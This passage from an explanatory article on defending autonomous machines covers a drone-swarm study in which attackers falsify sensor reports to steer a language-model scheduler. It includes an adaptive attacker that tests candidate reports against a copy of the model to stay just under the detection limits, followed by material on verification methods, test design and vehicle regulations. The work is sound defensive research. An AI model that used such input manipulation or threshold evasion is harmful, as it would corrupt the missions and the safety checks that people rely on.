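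$$\kappa=\frac{73.4}{73.4-1.9}\approx1.026$$

The measurements agreed with this prediction. The check detected 10% of attacks at *κ* = 1.01, 77% at 1.02 and all of them at or above the predicted limit.

The backlog check relies on counting. Suppose a sensor holds 28 packets and the attacker doubles the figure to 56. A drone collects 24 packets and four new ones arrive, which leaves eight, reported as 16. If the first report had been true, 32 packets would have remained after the visit, so the second report implies that −16 packets arrived. In general, the implied number of arrivals is

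$$\kappa\alpha-(\kappa-1)\mu$$

where *α* is the true number of arrivals and *μ* the number of packets collected. With at most four arrivals and 24 packets collected, this is always negative once *κ* exceeds 1.2. The attacker could avoid the test by keeping the drones away from that sensor, but the purpose of inflating its backlog was to attract them. Smaller changes also come to light eventually. In a slot when the drones collect nothing from the sensor and the true number of arrivals reaches its maximum of four, any inflation pushes the implied number above that maximum.

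This argument holds only if the defender knows the true maximum number of arrivals and has an accurate count of collected packets. In this design, the count comes from receipts that the drones send over a separate link. An insider who could also falsify those receipts could make the implied arrivals match the real ones exactly.

### When a correct rejection makes the mission worse

The simulation ran each combination of attacker and layers 30 times, with the same random events in every combination.

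| Attacker | Layers running | Cost (packets) | Attacker's exact schedule carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.9 | – |
| None | All five | 41.0 | – |
| Interceptor | None | 125.0 | 6.6% |
| Interceptor | Source check | 224.0 | 0.1% |
| Interceptor | Schedule check | 93.1 | 6.9% |
| Interceptor | Source and schedule checks | 165.5 | 0% |
| Interceptor | Source check and fallback | 89.4 | 0.2% |
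| Insider | Source check | 126.4 | 7.0% |
| Insider | Source check and cross-check | 220.1 | 0.2% |
| Insider | All five | 89.6 | 0.2% |
| Backlog attacker | All five | 40.9 | 0.1% |
| Adaptive attacker | All five | 43.2 | 0.1% |

*Average results from Homaei and colleagues. The last column counts only the slots in which all three drones went where the attacker wanted; random assignments would match in about one slot in 8,000.*

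The source check alone was no better than no defence against the insider. The cost was 126 packets with the check and 125 with no defence. The check kept the reported path loss within the physical range, but the insider could still triple one sensor's backlog and cut its reported energy to a third.

More surprisingly, the cost rose even when detection succeeded. The source check rejected every report that the interceptor had altered, and the attacker lost almost all control of the schedule, but the cost rose by 79%. Adding the cross-check against the insider had the same effect and raised the cost by 74% compared with the source check alone.

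This happened because the software replaced each rejected report with the last one it had accepted. The attack never stopped, so that report was never updated, and the language model kept planning from old data while the real backlogs changed. The attacker could no longer choose the schedule but still kept the scheduler from using current data.

The schedule check detected no attacks and left the interceptor with as much control as before. But it still removed 37.5% of the extra cost from the attack, because it made sure that no sensor went unserved for too long. Adding the source check raised the cost from 93 to 166 packets, even though each layer did its own job.

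The fallback repaired much of the damage by ignoring the current reports. It sent drones to the sensors that had waited longest, taking into account the last backlog that passed both the source check and the cross-check. The mission cost was still more than double that without an attack. Homaei and colleagues did not run the fallback through a whole mission without an attack, so some of the increase may come from the simple scheduler itself. They suggest replacing a rejected path loss with the value calculated from the drones' routes, which should be more accurate than an old reading, but they have not tested this.

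The defence did well against attackers who had to stay hidden. The adaptive attacker ran a copy of the language model, tried eight candidate reports in each slot and chose the most harmful one that the layers should accept. The average cost hardly changed, but in two of the 30 runs the cost rose by about 50 packets and the schedule check did not intervene. The result for the backlog attacker is weaker evidence because this attacker deliberately stayed within the calculated limit, so the test could not show whether the limit was right.

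These results all come from simulating a two-and-a-half-minute mission, with one small language model and one rule for replacing rejected reports. The drones could lose data but not crash. Some of the limits also depend on the layout. In an area 2 km wide instead of 100 m, the source check would allow a worst-case scaling of 1.65 instead of 1.32. The comparison between detection and response is still useful for other machines, since many also replace a rejected reading with an old or predicted value.

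### What a guarantee for the whole machine would need

Testing shows how a particular set of layers handles particular attacks. To guarantee protection, engineers need an argument that covers every attack within stated limits. One method is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers write down what each part assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. They then prove that every guarantee meets the assumptions of the parts that rely on it.

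A car 1.9 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide can move 0.8 m to either side of the centre before it leaves the lane. The figures below are invented to show what such a chain could look like.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Worst-case running times are correct | Every check and command finishes on time |
| Sensor interface | The attacker does not control the clock | Images are no more than 50 ms old |
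| Perception check | Images are recent, and a second source of position is honest | Any accepted position is within 0.7 m of the truth |
| Controller | The position error is at most 0.7 m, and wind pushes the car by at most 2 cm per step | The car stays within 0.8 m of the lane centre |
| Recovery | The alarm comes while the car is still in its lane | The car stops in its lane |

The controller's guarantee comes from a short calculation. Let *x* be the car's distance from the centre, *e* the perception error and *w* the push from the wind. If the controller corrects a fraction *k* of the measured distance at each step, then in a simplified model

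$$x(t+1)=x(t)-k\,[x(t)+e(t)]+w(t)$$

If the perception error never exceeds *ε* and the push never exceeds *ω*, a car that starts within *ε* + *ω*/*k* of the centre will stay within that distance. With *ε* = 0.7 m, *ω* = 0.02 m and *k* = 0.2, the limit is 0.8 m.

The feedback loop makes the argument circular. The perception check may be accurate only when the car is near the centre of the lane, and the car stays there only if the check is accurate. Engineers can avoid this circularity by reasoning one step at a time. The car starts near the centre, so the first perception error is within its bound. The car is therefore still near the centre at the next step, where the same reasoning applies. But the proof fails if a single error exceeds the bound, even if the car remains safe.

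Protecting the whole system also requires matching each part's guarantee to the next part's assumption. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety across the layers of robots and vehicles, argues that the main danger is a "broken semantic, temporal, or physical contract between modules". For example, a detector may meet its accuracy target and still miss the one object the planner needed to know about. A message may have the right format but be out of date.

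### What closed-loop verification has achieved

The bound on perception error is the hardest entry to fill in, because nobody can write down exactly how a neural network will respond to every image. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a "perception contract", which gives the set of outputs the network might produce for each true state of the car. The contract must satisfy two conditions. *Conformance* means that the network's actual outputs always fall within the set. *Correctness* means that the controller keeps the car safe whichever of those outputs it receives.

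On the road the car does not know its true state, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. Their software estimates which true states could have produced the network's output, picks the most dangerous one and gives it to the controller. If the camera indicates a gap of 20 m but the real gap could be anywhere from 14 to 23 m, the car behaves as if the gap were 14 m. They prove that this keeps the car safe as long as the network conforms to the contract and the measure of danger ranks the states correctly.

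The method was tested in the CARLA simulator on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. When a neural network handled perception for each of the two tasks, the car left its lane or hit the other vehicle in 45 of them, all in fog, rain or darkness. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average.

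In the other 12 cases the true state lay outside the estimated set, so the proof no longer applied. The researchers had learned the set from about 5,000 examples. The proof requires the set always to contain the true state, but it did so in only 91.2% of the test data. If the failures were independent, the chance of 20 frames without one would be 16%. Many failures evidently did no harm, since most drives ended safely, but the proof cannot explain why. The tests also covered bad weather but no attacker.

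Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, replace "always" with a stated probability. Their method has three steps:

1. They record thousands of runs and measure how wrong the perception network is at each moment.
2. They divide the possible positions of the machine into regions and calculate an error bound for each, such that all the errors in a new run stay within their bounds with 95% probability. Separate regions help because a LiDAR network, for example, makes its largest errors near a corner.
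3. They feed those bounds into a program that calculates every state the machine could reach, and check that none of them is unsafe.

One test used a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner between two walls. The verification showed, with 95% confidence, that the car would stay at least 21 cm from the walls for 50 control steps, or five seconds of driving. This took more than 200 hours of computation. Much of that time was needed because the car always steered fully left or fully right, and the program had to follow both possibilities whenever the error bound left the direction uncertain. Merging similar possibilities reduced the time to 49 hours, but also reduced the verified distance to 9 cm.

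Geng and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known and that new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. An attacker deliberately violates the second assumption. The guarantee also applies to one run at a time, so the errors could exceed their bounds in up to about one run in 20.

Other researchers are working on the gap between calculated and real conditions. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a test of whether a guarantee still holds in the environment where the machine will operate. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that some earlier verification of camera-based systems relied on measured precision and did not formally link actual perception errors to safety.

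For a machine under attack, the error bound would have to come from a defence rather than from recordings of normal operation. The drone-swarm study has such bounds, since its cross-check limits how far an insider can falsify the path loss, but it does not use them to bound the mission's cost. Geng and colleagues derive a bound on motion from an error bound, but they do not consider an attacker. Combining the two approaches would give the first steps of a guarantee under attack, at least for a simple machine.

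### Designing a test of the whole defence

Until such guarantees exist for realistic machines, designers depend on tests, and most published tests of defences do not cover a whole machine. In *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) reviewed 237 papers, 115 of them mainly about defences. Only 33 of those 115 concerned autonomous systems, and the other 82 came from general computer vision. They warn that static image benchmarks rarely capture what an attack does to a moving system.

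A sound test would put the complete defence in control of a machine, so that a false alarm or a late result changes what the sensors receive next. It would measure physical outcomes such as collisions, the smallest distance to an obstacle, broken traffic rules, unnecessary stops and unfinished missions. Detection rates would help explain these outcomes, but they are not enough on their own, because detection was perfect in the worst-performing drone-swarm runs. Feng, Zhang and colleagues also propose recording how far an error travelled through the machine, where a defence stopped it and how the machine recovered.

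In a test that removes layers from a defence, the attacker should know the defence and be able to redesign the attack for each version of it. Otherwise, the test shows only how the remaining layers handle an attack designed for a different version.

Removing each layer in turn tests whether it contributes anything, but if two layers both stop an attack, removing either one makes no difference and both look useless. In the drone-swarm study, the backlog and schedule checks added nothing to the other three layers against the insider, although the schedule check was valuable on its own against the interceptor. The test should therefore also try layers alone and in pairs, which would reveal combinations that do harm.

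Every version of the defence also has to run in varied weather and light, with and without an attack, and on the machine's own computer alongside all its other tasks.

Such a programme soon becomes large. A defence with five layers has seven basic versions (complete, absent, and with each layer removed in turn). Testing them against three attackers and without an attack, in eight combinations of weather and light, gives 224 cases. Thirty two-minute runs of each would take 224 hours. That is practical in simulation but not on a road, so engineers would have to choose the few most informative cases to test on hardware.

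Even if thirty runs all end without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a collision.

Simulators introduce errors of their own. Feng, Zhang and colleagues note that simulators often assume calibrated sensors, fixed delays and simple contact forces. Simulators also let researchers reset everything after a failure. A test that counts a reset as a recovery will overstate how well the machine copes, because a real robot may be left damaged or stuck.

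### How current tests compare

No defence described here has had a test that meets all these conditions. Three of the more thorough evaluations have different gaps.

| Condition | PhySense (object labels) | SpecGuard (drone and rover recovery) | Drone-swarm defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence in the control loop | No, recorded images and video | Yes, in simulation and on real vehicles | Yes, in simulation |
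| Adaptive attacker | Yes, three attacks | An attacking program during training | Yes, matched to the layers |
| Runs without an attack | Yes | Yes, with false alarms triggered on purpose | Yes |
| Varied conditions | Some driving after dark | Suburbs and high-rise districts | Radio-link quality |
| Parts removed or added | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timing on the machine's computer | No, desktop computer | Yes | No, desktop computer |
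| Outcome measured | Correct labels | Crashes, broken rules and completed missions | Lost packets |

SpecGuard comes closest to showing that a defence protects the whole system, but it protects vehicles from false position and motion data, and its tests did not include attacks on cameras or LiDAR. Tests of defences for camera-based perception usually don't cover the whole system. AD², for example, never ran in a moving car. In some of the stop-sign attacks, the car stopped despite the attack, so they could not show whether a defence worked.

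The gap exists partly because of the cost of closed-loop tests and partly because research groups tend to build one layer at a time. *Physical AI* argues that reliable autonomy takes more than better individual models and proposes judging whole systems by their robustness, efficiency, safety and need for human help. Feng, Zhang and colleagues similarly think defences should form one closed loop of monitoring, verification and intervention instead of being added separately to each layer.

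### What the rules for cars require

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is the consolidated text of an international regulation that sets cybersecurity conditions a new type of vehicle must meet before an authority approves it. Countries outside Europe also apply the regulation. The UK approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements closely match those of ISO 21434, the cybersecurity standard that Kühr and colleagues used to rate camera attacks.

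The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a system for managing cybersecurity from the development of a vehicle type until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road. It must then exhaustively assess the risks to each vehicle type, add proportionate protections and test whether they work. The vehicle must also be able to detect attacks, respond to them and log data for investigation.

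The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle to confirm that the protections are in place. It tests a sample of the protections, concentrating on risks rated high in the assessment. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done "appropriate and sufficient testing" of how well the protections work.

Under these clauses, each authority chooses its own test methods and minimum performance levels and shares them through a database where other authorities can comment. The clauses do not require a closed-loop test, an adaptive attacker or a maximum collision rate. This flexibility lets authorities adapt their tests to new attacks, but two approved cars may have passed quite different tests.

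It is also unclear how far the regulation covers altered objects. UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a road sign leaves every component working as designed. Signals injected into a sensor fit the definition better. An amendment adopted in 2023, WP.29's *UN R155* (2023), improved the regulation's explanations and examples of spoofing threats.

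The regulation goes further than most research in requiring manufacturers to keep monitoring vehicles after sale, analyse data from them for signs of attack and reassess whether the existing protections still work. This monitoring could reveal false alarms and changes in sensing conditions that no test before approval had covered.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) starts from the behaviour of the whole vehicle. It covers the risk that an AI component will make a vehicle behave unsafely because of inadequate output, a systematic error or a random hardware fault. It also covers interactions with AI outside the vehicle that can affect the vehicle's safety. Its scope does not list deliberate attacks among these causes, so a carmaker would need to combine it with the cybersecurity rules.

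The document describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. Such an argument resembles the chain of assumptions and guarantees above, but it may rest on test results and expert judgement as well as proof. The document covers machine learning in general, without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard, and ISO had marked it for revision by February 2026.
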